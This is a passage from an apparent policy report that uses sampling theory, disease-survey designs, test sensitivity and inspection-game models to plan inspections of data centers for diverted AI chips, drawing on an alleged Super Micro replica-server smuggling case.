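Five is the cheapest fixed number of sheep to test per herd. The equation above gives 5.4 for the same costs after allowing for the imperfect test (own arithmetic), although it ignores the many herds with fewer than five sheep. The agreement suggests the equation is accurate enough for planning, but it is not field evidence, because both results come from probability models.

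*Analysis of sampling strategies to substantiate freedom from disease in large areas* (Ziller, Selhorst and colleagues, 2002) compares testing a fixed number of sheep per herd with adjusting the number to the size of the herd. It looks at a bacterial infection, *Brucella melitensis*, in German sheep, which live mostly in small holdings. The two plans that adjust for herd size each cost over 10 percent more than testing five sheep per herd. That result may not carry over to chips, because half of the simulated herds have eight sheep or fewer, and rounding up to a whole animal wastes tests in herds that small.

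*Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* proposes a survey for a fatal brain disease of deer and their relatives that does not weigh the two costs against each other. A country would test 30 animals in each of up to 100 areas over three years. This gives a 95 percent chance of including an infected area in the sample if 3 percent of areas are infected, and a 95 percent chance of finding the disease in such an area if 10 percent of its animals have it. Applying the same 95 percent rule inside data centers would mean 14 checks per facility with f at 20 percent, almost the same as in the cheapest plan, and 149 with f at 2 percent, about twice as many as in the cheapest plan (own arithmetic). When losses are small, inspectors do better to spend the money on visiting more facilities and accept that they will overlook diversion at some of them.

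The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) publishes a formula for the number of farms to visit. Unlike the formula for P above, it allows for the fact that veterinarians draw from a limited number of farms and don't visit any of them twice. With the symbols used here and a desired probability p, the version in APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables* is

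n = [1 − (1 − p)^(1/(d × N))] × [N − 0.5 × (h × d × N − 1)] / h

In the running example, again with d at 2 percent and f at 20 percent, inspectors would need 143 visits with 15 checks each for a 95 percent chance of catching a diversion, at a cost of about $493,000. With 100 checks each they would still need 138 visits, at a cost of $828,000, and with two checks each they would need 386 visits, at a cost of nearly $1.2 million (own arithmetic).

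Veterinarians also save money by visiting farms where disease is more likely. Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011), in *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, looked for two cattle diseases in Switzerland and wanted a 99 percent chance of detecting either if 0.2 percent of herds were infected. By focusing on farms with known risk factors, they reduced the sample to 1,241 farms for one disease and 1,750 for the other. A random sample from a very large number of farms would need about 2,300, even with perfect tests (own arithmetic). Kopacka points out that the smallest possible sample would come entirely from the highest-risk group, which is often undesirable. Sampling this way would be particularly unwise for chips, because smugglers could learn which facilities inspectors skip.

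An inspection survey that finds no missing chips doesn't prove that none are missing. Surveys for animal disease have the same limit. According to the documentation for epiR, a software package for epidemiologists, "disease freedom" means that prevalence is probably below the level the survey was designed to detect. Only a perfect test of every animal could prove that none are infected. If inspectors make 15 checks at each of 173 facilities and find nothing missing, it is unlikely that 20 facilities have each lost a fifth of their chips. But if only five facilities had, the inspectors would still miss all five about 43 percent of the time (own arithmetic).

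The design prevalence is also harder to choose for chips than for animal diseases. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, a design for surveys of 14 animal diseases across India, takes its prevalence figures from the pooled results of earlier studies. Chip inspectors have no such studies, and an operator, unlike an infection, may deliberately keep the share of missing chips low.

### Allowing for innocent gaps

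Disease surveys are usually designed on the assumption that every positive result is correct. Ausvet's online calculator, which finds the cheapest two-stage plan, also relies on this assumption unless veterinarians retest every positive animal. Chip inspectors would similarly have to follow up each missing serial number to rule out an unrecorded replacement.

Suppose that nobody has recorded the past year's replacements, which occurred at the 0.45 percent rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Inspectors who make 15 checks at an honest facility would then have a 6.5 percent chance of finding a serial number missing, so they would raise about 11 false alarms over 173 visits. On the deep plan, they would raise about 36 false alarms over 100 visits (own arithmetic).

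Inspectors could reduce false alarms by opening an investigation only when at least two chips are missing at a facility. With f at 20 percent, the best plan would be about 23 checks at each of 162 facilities. The chance of catching a diversion would fall by only about one percentage point, to 96 percent, and inspectors could expect fewer than one false alarm in the whole program (own arithmetic). These figures assume that unrecorded replacements are spread evenly. An operator with very poor records would still trigger an investigation.

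### Surveys of vaccination coverage

Health workers use thresholds of this kind to judge vaccination campaigns. Their method, lot quality assurance sampling, began in factories, where inspectors reject a batch if a sample contains too many defects. In a vaccination survey, the batch is a district and the defects are children the campaign missed. *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition* cites a review of 805 health studies that used the method, nearly all of which sampled people individually from the whole area. Some later surveys reduced travel by selecting villages first and then people within them.

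Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, calculated the cheapest designs for checking the records of community health workers in Rwanda. Supervisors would draw some of the workers in an area, revisit some of the households each one looks after, and compare what they find with the worker's register. They want at most a 10 percent chance of passing an area where a quarter of the entries are wrong, and at most a 10 percent chance of failing one where only 5 percent are wrong. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the costs are as follows:

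| Workers × households each | $500 per worker, $10 per household | $300 per worker, $50 per household |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 68 | $2,360 | $7,400 |
| 3 × 15 | **$1,950** | $3,150 |
| 4 × 9 | $2,360 | **$3,000** |
| 5 × 6 | $2,800 | **$3,000** |
| 20 × 1 | $10,200 | $7,000 |

The cheapest designs use 15 households per worker at a cost ratio of 50 and six or nine at a ratio of 6. The formula for estimating a loss gives about 21 and 7 for the same figures (own arithmetic), so the square-root rule is a fair guide here too. This makes sense because supervisors need a rough estimate of the error rate, not just a single error, to tell 5 percent from 25 percent.

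Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues also found that a survey with too few clusters can exceed its error limits no matter how many households supervisors visit in each. With a correlation of 0.2, this happened when they visited households under only two or three workers. In simulations where the correlation was higher than planned, visiting nine households under each of four workers exceeded the limits more often than visiting three under each of nine workers, even though it covered more households. An inspectorate that is unsure how strongly missing chips cluster has the same reason to lean toward visiting more data centers.

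Extra visits don't always change what officials decide. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative normally checks ten children in each of six settlements per district. In *Cluster Lot Quality Assurance Sampling* (2014), Okayasu, Brown and colleagues surveyed 16 settlements in each of four Nigerian districts. For each district, they took all 8,008 possible sets of six settlements and compared each set's rating, on a four-level scale, with the rating from all 16. Depending on the district, between 56 and 85 percent of the smaller samples gave the same rating as the full one, and most of the errors made a district look better than it was. Collecting the data took 3.2 days for the larger survey, instead of 1.6. They concluded that the extra precision was not worth the effort.

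Their conclusion only weakly supports making fewer visits to data centers. They treated the rating from 16 settlements as correct, although it had its own errors. They also kept the number of children per settlement at ten, so they did not test different splits of the same budget. The polio program repeats its campaigns several times a year and can correct a wrong rating the next time, whereas an inspectorate that misses a diverting facility may not get a second chance before the chips leave the country.

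Minetti, Riera-Montes and colleagues (2012) were more critical in *Performance of small cluster surveys and the clustered LQAS design*. They used survey data from 41 health areas in Mali to simulate samples of ten clusters with five people each, under three pass marks. Under every pass mark, at least a third of the areas had at least a 25 percent risk of being rated wrongly. Almost all the errors would have led to unnecessary vaccination. Most of the areas at risk had vaccination coverage between the level that should clearly pass and the level that should clearly fail, where a small sample can't separate good from bad. Chip inspectors would have the same difficulty if an operator sold about as many chips as others lose through poor record-keeping.

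Minetti and colleagues suggest improving accuracy by visiting more clusters or judging smaller areas. They also note that surveyors could save time by stopping once they find enough unvaccinated people to fail an area. Chip inspectors would save little time this way. If 2 percent of facilities are diverting chips, inspectors will have to complete every planned check on at least 98 percent of visits, unless a record-keeping error ends a visit early.

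In both countries, coverage varied more between places than the standard designs assumed. The polio guidelines assumed a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between settlements, but Okayasu and colleagues found 12 to 23. In Mali, the variation was above 10 points in 17 of the 41 areas. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, compared how existing methods describe clustering. They found that the choice of description could change the sample size substantially, and that none appeared to fit the observed data. Chip inspectors' assumptions about clustering could be further off, because the intraclass correlations in Mali ranged from about zero to 0.17, while the known diversion cases are compatible with anything from below 0.05 to nearly 1.

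## Is it better to check more chips or to check each chip more closely?

The plans so far assume that a serial check always reveals a missing chip. A convincing fake would pass that check, and prosecutors allege that smugglers have already used thousands of fakes. Inspectors at a facility could therefore spend money on checking more closely that each chip is real, instead of on reading more serial numbers.

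### The replica servers

The three men charged in the Super Micro case are the co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that the men staged thousands of replica servers where a buyer in Southeast Asia claimed to be storing its purchases.

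They allegedly used some of the replicas twice, first for an audit by Super Micro's compliance team in August 2025 and later for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. According to the Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker before the second visit unpacking replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates the Commerce Department inspection to December 2025.

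*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) gives more details from the indictment. Sun allegedly said that staging the August audit would take about 100 people, and later told Liaw that it had run smoothly and included 2,107 units in three warehouses. Super Micro's compliance worker was allegedly elsewhere during the audit, at entertainment paid for by the buyer.

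These are all allegations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists Sun's four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang.

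In December 2024, Reuters' *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up* relayed a report by The Information that some customers had copied serial numbers from Super Micro servers and attached them to other servers. Smugglers had reportedly also changed the serial numbers in some servers' operating systems. Five people involved in smuggling claimed that they had so far evaded detection in Super Micro's inspections. These accounts come from unnamed people, some of them smugglers, but they suggest that neither a label nor a serial number reported by the operator's software is reliable on its own.

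### Four ways to test a chip

Reading a label is the cheapest test. It can reveal an empty slot, a serial number not on the list, or the same number in two places, but not that a sticker was copied or transferred. Earlier estimates put the cost of a scan at $7.50 if it takes three minutes and $30 if it takes 12.

In a powered-on query, inspectors use software to read the chip's serial number, which they cannot do with a non-working replica. If the server is already running, the query takes seconds and may take less effort than finding the label, but the number comes through an operating system that the operator controls and may have altered. Inspectors could restart the server from their own drive and time a calculation that only a real chip could finish quickly. This takes longer and interrupts the operator's work. For servers in boxes, like those in the alleged scheme, inspectors would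 also have to unpack them and find a suitable power supply.

A deeper version of the query reads an identifier that the manufacturer, usually TSMC, burned into the silicon. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, says an inspector can read it with inexpensive tools through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package. The identifier is stored in tiny fuses that can't be restored once blown, so a smuggler could damage the number but could not change it to a number of their choice without rebuilding the circuit. The post infers from industry practice that AI chips carry such identifiers and does not report a test on one. Inspectors would also need a list matching the identifiers to the declared serial numbers.

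A device that imitates the chip could still repeat a copied identifier. A cryptographic challenge is meant to prevent this. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and replaying an earlier answer fails because the number changes each time. The test works only on chips that have such a key, and only if the key has stayed secret. It also doesn't prove that the chip is in the room, since a fake server could forward the challenge to the real chip in another country. To guard against this, inspectors could unplug the network cables or time the answer, because a signal through optical fiber takes at least 20 milliseconds to reach a chip 2,000 kilometers away and return (own arithmetic).

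Physical examination ranges from opening a server and looking for the chips to sending a chip to a laboratory. Opening the server would reveal an empty case. A laboratory can look for signs that someone has opened a chip's package and closed it again, such as damaged surfaces or mismatched materials. nacicankaya expects traces of the acids used to open a package to remain detectable, but found no published demonstration of this as a test for tampering. Even a thorough examination may not show whether the chip works, so inspectors might still need to switch it on.

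No prices appear to have been published for challenges or physical examinations in chip inspections. At the earlier estimate of $1.14 an hour, a chip that spends a week in a laboratory loses about $190 of computing time (own arithmetic), but the specialists' fees could be much higher.

### When a better test is worth its price

The sensitivity of a test, s, is the probability that it reveals a missing or fake chip when inspectors check one. If a share f of the declared chips at a facility is missing or fake, one check exposes the diversion with probability s × f. The chance that a visit with m checks exposes it, which was 1 − (1 − f)^m for a perfect test, becomes

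h = 1 − (1 − s × f)^m

The formula assumes that each fake passes or fails independently of the others.

Suppose a diverting operator has replaced a fifth of its chips with replicas. A label scan costs $30 and detects 10 percent of them, while a powered-on test costs $120, or 48 minutes of an inspector's time, and detects 90 percent. These values are assumptions, not measurements. With visits at $3,000, the best plan for each test is:

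| Test | s × f | Best m | Cost per visit | Chance of exposure on a visit | Chance of exposure per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label scan | 2% | 75 | $5,250 | 78% | 14.9% |
| Powered-on test | 18% | 10 | $4,200 | 86% | 20.5% |

The powered-on test gives inspectors 38 percent more detection per dollar, although each check costs four times as much (own arithmetic). It also leaves more money for travel, so inspectors with $600,000 could make 142 visits instead of 114. If 2 percent of facilities are diverting chips, the inspectors' chance of catching at least one would rise from 83 to 92 percent.

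A simple rule identifies the better test without a search for the best m. Let λ = −ln(1 − s × f) and x = λ × m. The chance of exposure per dollar is then

(1 − e^(−x)) / (c_v + x × c_s / λ)

Price and sensitivity appear only in c_s / λ, so the test with the smaller c_s / λ is better, whatever a visit costs. When s × f is small, λ is close to s × f, so inspectors can compare the tests by dividing each one's price by its sensitivity, which gives $300 for the label scan and $133 for the powered-on test. Under the exact formula, the two tests would be equally good if the scan detected about 24 percent of replicas, or if the powered-on test cost about $295 (own arithmetic).

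The ranking reverses when the operator leaves the slots empty. Both tests then reveal every missing chip, and 15 scans per visit give about 32 percent more detection per dollar than ten powered-on tests (own arithmetic). Inspectors therefore need to consider both how an operator would hide a loss and how large it might be.

### When every replica passes

The plan of 75 scans depends on errors being independent, which is doubtful. If one workshop made all the replicas and the same people attached the labels, a scan that misses one replica will probably miss the rest.

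Suppose that a tenth of diverting operators have poor replicas that any scan reveals, and the others have replicas that pass every scan. Average sensitivity is still 10 percent, but a visit now exposes a diverting facility with probability

s × [1 − (1 − f)^m]

However many scans inspectors make, this can never exceed 10 percent. The table compares the same two plans when errors are independent and when all the replicas at a facility pass or fail together, again with 2 percent of facilities diverting (own arithmetic):

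| Plan for $600,000 | Chance of catching at least one, independent errors | Chance of catching at least one, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75 label scans at each of 114 facilities | 83% | 20% |
| 10 powered-on tests at each of 142 facilities | 92% | 90% |

Shared errors also change the best number of scans per facility, m, to about 15, the same as for a perfect test, because s now multiplies the whole expression. With 15 scans at each of 173 facilities, inspectors would have a 28 percent chance of catching a diversion, which is better than 20 percent but still poor. If every operator's replicas pass the scan, inspectors have no chance of catching a diversion under any plan.

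Inspectors themselves can be a source of shared error, because an auditor who is corrupt or away from the warehouse makes every check there worthless. The indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor to do an earlier audit in 2024, according to Gerut. If there had been 500 replicas at the August audit, and each had independently had at least a 1 percent chance of being detected, the chance that all 500 would pass would have been below 1 percent (own arithmetic). If the audit did run as smoothly as Sun allegedly claimed, the errors were almost certainly shared, but the allegations don't establish whether the replicas were convincing or nobody looked closely.

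A few strong tests would have been more useful there than thousands of label checks. If every server in a warehouse is a replica (f = 1), two independent powered-on tests, each with 90 percent sensitivity, have a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one.

Inspectors who don't know whether to expect empty slots or replicas can mix the two tests. The next table assumes that diverting operators have lost a fifth of their chips and that all replicas pass the label scan (own arithmetic):

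| Checks per visit | Facilities visited | Chance of catching, empty slots | Chance of catching, replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 label scans | 173 | 97% | 0% |
| 10 label scans and 5 powered-on tests | 153 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 powered-on tests | 142 | 92% | 92% |

Using only powered-on tests lowers inspectors' chance of catching an operator who leaves empty slots by about four percentage points, but it lets them detect replicas, which they would otherwise always miss. At these prices, giving up 31 visits to pay for better tests is worthwhile unless replicas are very unlikely.

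Low sensitivity also makes inspectors underestimate how many chips are missing. If operators have replaced 10,000 chips with replicas and scans detect a tenth of them, inspectors will estimate a loss of about 1,000. Scanning more chips would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1,000. Inspectors who knew the sensitivity could correct the estimate by dividing by it. They could measure the sensitivity by hiding their own replicas among real servers and counting how many their colleagues find, though smugglers' replicas may be easier or harder to detect.

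### Testing a whole rack at once

Inspectors could go beyond checking all eight chips in a server at once and test a whole rack. They could run a calculation that needs all 72 chips in a rack and time it, since a rack with missing or fake chips should finish late or not at all. Statisticians call this a group test. If a rack test never raises a false alarm, the chance that it exposes a diversion is

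s × [1 − (1 − f)^72]

If an operator takes 2 percent of its chips, one at a time from random places, about 77 percent of its racks will be missing at least one. If a rack test costs $300 and detects a missing chip 90 percent of the time, the best plan is to test two racks at each of 166 facilities. With 2 percent of facilities diverting chips this way, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of those facilities, compared with 83 percent for the best plan using $30 checks of single chips, even if those checks were perfect (own arithmetic). After a rack failed the test, inspectors would still have to test its chips individually to find out which were missing and why.

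This advantage depends on the test detecting one missing chip among 72. The basic model in the maize-testing paper by Montesinos-López and colleagues assumes constant sensitivity, but they note that other models allow for dilution, which makes a single positive harder to detect in a large mixture. One missing chip would reduce a rack's total speed by only about 1.4 percent, which ordinary variation might hide. If the test could detect only losses of four or more chips, 6 percent of the racks in the example would fail it instead of 77 percent (own arithmetic).

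Rack tests also do badly when all the losses are in one rack. If a facility with 14 racks has lost 20 chips from a single rack, testing two racks has only about a 13 percent chance of finding the loss. Checking 75 individual chips without error, chosen at random across the facility, would have a 78 percent chance (own arithmetic).

A successful deception also hides more chips. An operator who can falsify the timing, or secretly pass part of the calculation to another rack, can hide up to 72 missing chips at once. To prevent this, inspectors would need to disconnect the rack from the others and measure the time with their own equipment. They could also challenge a few individual chips in different racks, so that an operator would have to defeat two unrelated tests.

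## What if the operator plans the diversion around the inspections?

An operator who controls many facilities and knows how inspectors divide their effort can choose how strongly the missing chips cluster, whereas the plans so far treat clustering as something inspectors could measure. A government that wanted to break an AI agreement would be in this position, and Scher and Thiergart expect attempts at evasion to come from well-resourced states. Suppose an operator wants to remove 10,000 of the million chips in the running example and can take them from any of the 1,000 facilities. The operator has the best chance of escaping detection if it empties ten facilities completely.

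### Why emptying whole facilities is safest for the operator

The earlier formula for the chance that a visit exposes a diverting facility, 1 − (1 − f)^m, is equal to

f × [1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … + (1 − f)^(m−1)]

The bracket has one term for each check, and each term is the probability that all the earlier checks found nothing. Multiplying by the diverting share d gives the chance that a visit to a randomly chosen facility exposes a diversion:

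d × f × [1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … + (1 − f)^(m−1)]

The operator has already decided how many chips to take, so d × f is fixed at 1 percent and the pattern of losses affects only the bracket. The first term in the bracket is always 1, but every later term gets smaller as f grows. If m is above 1, taking more chips from fewer facilities therefore lowers the chance of detection. If m is 1, the bracket contains only the first term, so the pattern makes no difference.

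An operator could also take different shares from different facilities. Each facility would then have its own bracket. No bracket can be smaller than 1, so no pattern is harder to detect than emptying whole facilities.

The table shows the chance of catching at least one diversion when 10,000 chips are missing (own arithmetic, treating all draws as independent):

| Plan for $600,000 | 10 facilities emptied | 20 facilities lose half | 50 facilities lose a fifth | Every facility loses ten chips |
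|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 check at each of 198 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 5 checks at each of 190 | 85% | 98% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 15 checks at each of 173 | 82% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 checks at each of 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

With one check per facility, inspectors have an 86 percent chance of detecting the diversion whatever the operator does. No other plan does as well against emptied facilities, so inspectors who care only about the worst case should visit as many facilities as they can. But making five checks per facility instead of one lowers their chance against emptied facilities by only about one percentage point and raises it by at least 11 points in the other cases. Against emptied facilities, fifteen checks lower it by about four points, and a hundred lower it by 23.

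Emptying whole facilities also makes the national loss harder to estimate, because it raises ρ to 1. Under the middle plan, the typical error would be about 7,700 chips, twice the error at a ρ of 0.2 (own arithmetic).

If facilities differ in size, the operator can also choose which ones to empty. Suppose one of the 1,000 facilities holds 10,000 chips and the operator empties only that one. Inspectors who give every facility the same chance of a visit would have at most a 20 percent chance of going there. If they instead pick facilities with probability proportional to size, each draw has a 1 percent chance of picking the emptied one, and 198 draws bring the chance back up to 86 percent (own arithmetic).

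An operator could also divert chips from facilities that inspectors skip because they are small. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together support a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

An operator who learns of a visit in advance might refill an emptied facility with chips from another one. Inspectors who only count chips would not notice. Unless the operator had also changed the labels, checking serial numbers would reveal the borrowed chips, because their numbers belong to a different facility.

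### When an empty facility would attract attention

A facility that has lost all its chips uses little electricity and can't serve its customers. Baker and colleagues discuss putting power meters in data centers to help check that the declared uses of the chips add up to the expected total. These meters might also reveal an emptied facility, though an operator could try to hide the loss by running older chips or heaters. Customers who rent computing power would probably complain if most of it disappeared.

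Suppose these signals reveal any loss above a certain share of a facility's chips. An operator who wants to avoid them but otherwise concentrate the losses will take exactly that share from each affected facility. Inspectors then know which f to plan for, and the earlier formula for catching diversion gives the best number of checks:

| Largest loss that goes unnoticed | Best m | Facilities visited | Chance of catching, 10,000 chips missing | Chance of catching, 2,000 chips missing |
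|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 198 | 86% | 33% |
| 50% | 6 | 188 | 98% | 52% |
| 20% | 15 | 173 | Over 99.9% | 81% |
| 5% | 41 | 141 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Power meters that reliably revealed any loss above a fifth would raise the chance of catching a diversion of 2,000 chips from 33 to 81 percent if inspectors also made more checks at each facility. With only one check per facility, the chance would stay at 33 percent. These figures are our own arithmetic.

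Planning for such a limit is fairly safe even if no limit exists. If inspectors made 15 checks per facility and the operator emptied two facilities without anyone noticing, the chance of catching the diversion would be 29 percent instead of 33 percent (own arithmetic).

Chips in storage are an exception, since they use no electricity and have no customers. The replica servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly in warehouses. At sites like these, inspectors should assume that the operator could have taken everything and make a few careful checks at as many sites as possible.

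Other safeguards affect the operator's choice differently. Baker and colleagues also discuss whistleblower programs, whose effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Taking a fifth of the chips from 50 facilities probably requires more accomplices than emptying ten, which gives the operator another reason to take the chips from fewer facilities. Scher and Thiergart suggest installing security cameras to make sure no chips leave. Cameras would probably make it harder to remove a thousand chips than a few at a time.

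### Losses that look like breakdowns

Operators have a reason to spread their losses thinly if they can pass them off as unrecorded replacements of broken chips.

Suppose 2 percent of the serial numbers at honest facilities are missing for innocent reasons, and an operator has raised the figure to 5 percent at one facility by selling chips. With 59 checks, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing at that facility, but also about a 70 percent chance at an honest one (own arithmetic). One missing chip would therefore be very weak evidence of diversion.

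To tell the two facilities apart, inspectors need to estimate the missing share accurately enough to distinguish 5 percent from 2 percent. Suppose they accept a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest facility and want a 90 percent chance of recognising the dishonest one. They would set a threshold between the two shares. It has to be 1.645 standard errors above 2 percent to keep false accusations down to one in 20, and 1.282 standard errors below 5 percent to catch nine out of ten dishonest facilities. The two distances must add up to the gap of 3 percentage points, which gives

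m = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.282 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / 0.03]²

or about 289 checks. (In a facility with only 1,000 chips, about 225 would be enough, because inspectors would be checking a large fraction of the total.) A visit with 289 checks would cost $11,670, so $600,000 would cover 51 facilities (own arithmetic). Innocent losses therefore call for much deeper inspections if inspectors have to judge each facility separately.

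Inspectors can avoid much of this expense by judging the operator as a whole. Fifteen checks at each of 20 facilities give them 300 in total, enough to tell whether the operator is missing 5 percent of its chips overall or only 2 percent. The same approach works if the operator takes ten chips from each of the 1,000 facilities. Suppose a year's unrecorded replacements account for another 0.45 percent, as before. With 15 checks at each of 173 facilities, inspectors should find about 12 serial numbers missing if the operator is honest and about 38 if it is not (own arithmetic). But they can tell these cases apart only if they know the normal replacement rate and it is similar across facilities. If it varies a lot, a high total could just mean that the sample included several facilities with unreliable hardware.

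A fixed allowance for innocent losses would let an operator hide some diversion within it. If inspectors ignored losses of up to 2 percent and honest losses were actually 0.45 percent, an operator could take about 15,500 chips from the million without exceeding the allowance (own arithmetic). Inspectors would do better to ask for evidence about each missing chip, such as the broken chip itself or the manufacturer's record of its return. If operators could document nearly every innocent loss, a single undocumented loss would again justify an investigation.

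### Inspection games

An inspection game is a game-theory model in which an inspector decides where to look and an inspected party decides whether and where to break the rules, each considering the other's likely choice. Much of the research on these games concerns nuclear safeguards and smuggling.

In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (2004), Avenhaus and Kilgour study an inspector who divides a fixed amount of effort between two parties and can miss violations. Hohzaki, who has worked on similar models, describes this one as a single-round game with two countries as the inspected parties. Avenhaus and Kilgour find that the inspector should spread the effort over both parties if each additional unit raises the chance of detection by less than the one before (a concave curve), but should pick one party at random and concentrate on it if each additional unit raises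 the chance by more (a convex curve).

A visit to a data center has features of both curves. The first $3,000 only gets inspectors into the facility, with no chance of detecting anything. After that, each check adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. If Avenhaus and Kilgour's reasoning carries over, inspectors should choose some facilities at random, because spending only part of the entry cost achieves nothing, and should leave each one once further checks add too little. This leads back to the earlier rule of maximizing the chance of detection per dollar (own derivation).

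Avenhaus and Kilgour also find that fixed rules for distributing inspections can waste a lot of effort. For example, a treaty that guaranteed every country the same number of visits could send inspectors to places with few chips.

Later work covers more than two parties. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) gives a method for assigning staff to facilities in several countries that each act in their own interest. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) also models how to divide inspections among any number of states, mainly under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

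*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) is closer to the case of an operator with many facilities. It models one inspector, one potential violator and many sites. The violator breaks the rules at no more than one site, and its expected gain there falls linearly as the inspector puts more effort into that site. If the budget is too small to prevent every violation, the inspector should inspect the most tempting sites just enough to make them equally tempting. Sites that are already less tempting than that need no inspections. For data centers, this supports giving equally tempting facilities the same chance of a visit and visiting larger ones more often.

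Surprisingly, a larger budget sometimes leaves the inspector in the model worse off, because at certain points it leads the violator to start using another site.

*Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) models an adversary who hides many items across locations with limited space. The inspector assigns detectors of varying quality, at most one to each location, and neither side knows exactly what resources the other has. The inspector's best strategy is to divide the locations into zones, put the best detectors in the zones with the largest locations, and rotate the detectors at random so that every location within a zone has the same chance of detection. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) models identical inspection teams whose chance of success can differ between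 locations. In both models, the inspector can carry out the best strategy by choosing at random from a fairly short list of plans.

Unlike the chip operator, McCann and Dahan's adversary gains nothing from concentrating the items, because their inspector aims to find as much contraband as possible on average. On the deep plan, chip inspectors would also find an average of 100 missing chips whether the operator had emptied ten facilities or taken a fifth of the chips from 50. But with ten emptied facilities, they would find nothing 37 percent of the time and at least 100 missing chips the rest of the time (own arithmetic), so concentration helps an operator who fears being caught even once.

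In the models by Deutsch and colleagues, McCann and Dahan, and Bahamondes and Dahan, an inspector should not leave one site safer for the violator than another that is equally useful to them. None of the three separates the effort of reaching a site from the effort of each check there, so they help choose facilities but not set m.

McCann and Dahan also found that the inspector's best plan is the same even if the adversary has studied past inspections and knows how likely each location is to be inspected, as long as it doesn't know where the next inspection will be. The inspector gains nothing by hiding how good its detectors are. So chip inspectors could probably publish how many visits and checks they plan to make, but they should keep the names of the facilities secret until the visits and choose the serial numbers on arrival.

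Information about the adversary, however, can be valuable. In a case study of drug smuggling through California seaports, McCann and Dahan estimate that reducing uncertainty about the size of shipments could raise the value of seized drugs by up to $20 million a year. They did not study chip smuggling, but intelligence about how many chips an operator is trying to move could similarly help inspectors decide where to look and how many checks to make.

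### How much detection is enough to deter diversion?

An inspectorate can prevent a diversion without detecting it if the operator expects to lose more than it would gain. By the time inspectors find chips missing, the operator has usually sold them or put them to use. Suppose the diversion is worth G to the operator, and getting caught costs it L in fines, confiscated profits and lost business. If the probability of detection is P, the operator expects to gain G − P × L, so diversion doesn't pay if

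P > G / L

A 20 percent chance of detection is therefore enough if the penalty is more than five times the gain, and a 50 percent chance is enough if it is more than twice. In the model by Deutsch and colleagues, the total inspection budget must cover a similar ratio of gain to penalty at every site. If it does, and no site has a limit on inspections that leaves violations profitable, the violator can't profit anywhere.

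The table gives the penalty needed to deter an operator from emptying one facility or ten (own arithmetic), assuming that catching the operator at one facility leads to an investigation that uncovers the whole diversion.

| Plan for $600,000 | Chance of catching, one facility emptied | Penalty needed | Chance of catching, ten facilities emptied | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 check at each of 198 | 20% | 5.1 × gain | 86% | 1.2 × gain |
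| 15 checks at each of 173 | 17% | 5.8 × gain | 82% | 1.2 × gain |
| 100 checks at each of 100 | 10% | 10 × gain | 63% | 1.6 × gain |

Small diversions need a larger penalty relative to the gain because inspectors are less likely to find them. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator earns $10,000 from each diverted chip. Emptying one facility brings in $10 million, so to deter this the penalty would have to exceed about $58 million on the plan with 15 checks and $100 million on the deep plan. Emptying ten facilities brings in $100 million, so even with 15 checks the penalty would have to exceed $121 million (own arithmetic). With 15 checks, a fixed fine of $60 million would therefore deter the smaller diversion but not the larger one, which is a reason to make the fine grow with the number of missing chips.

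Deterrence depends on the chance of being punished, which can be much lower than the chance that inspectors find a missing chip. If operators could explain away half of all discoveries as broken hardware, the penalty would have to be twice as large. Replica servers that fooled inspectors on half of their visits to facilities that divert chips would have a similar effect.

The operator must also know about the inspections and take them seriously. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on verification, examines games in which the inspector announces a strategy in advance to deter violations. It points out that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases and that both sides want to avoid false alarms. An inspectorate that accused many honest operators would burden them without making diversion any less attractive.

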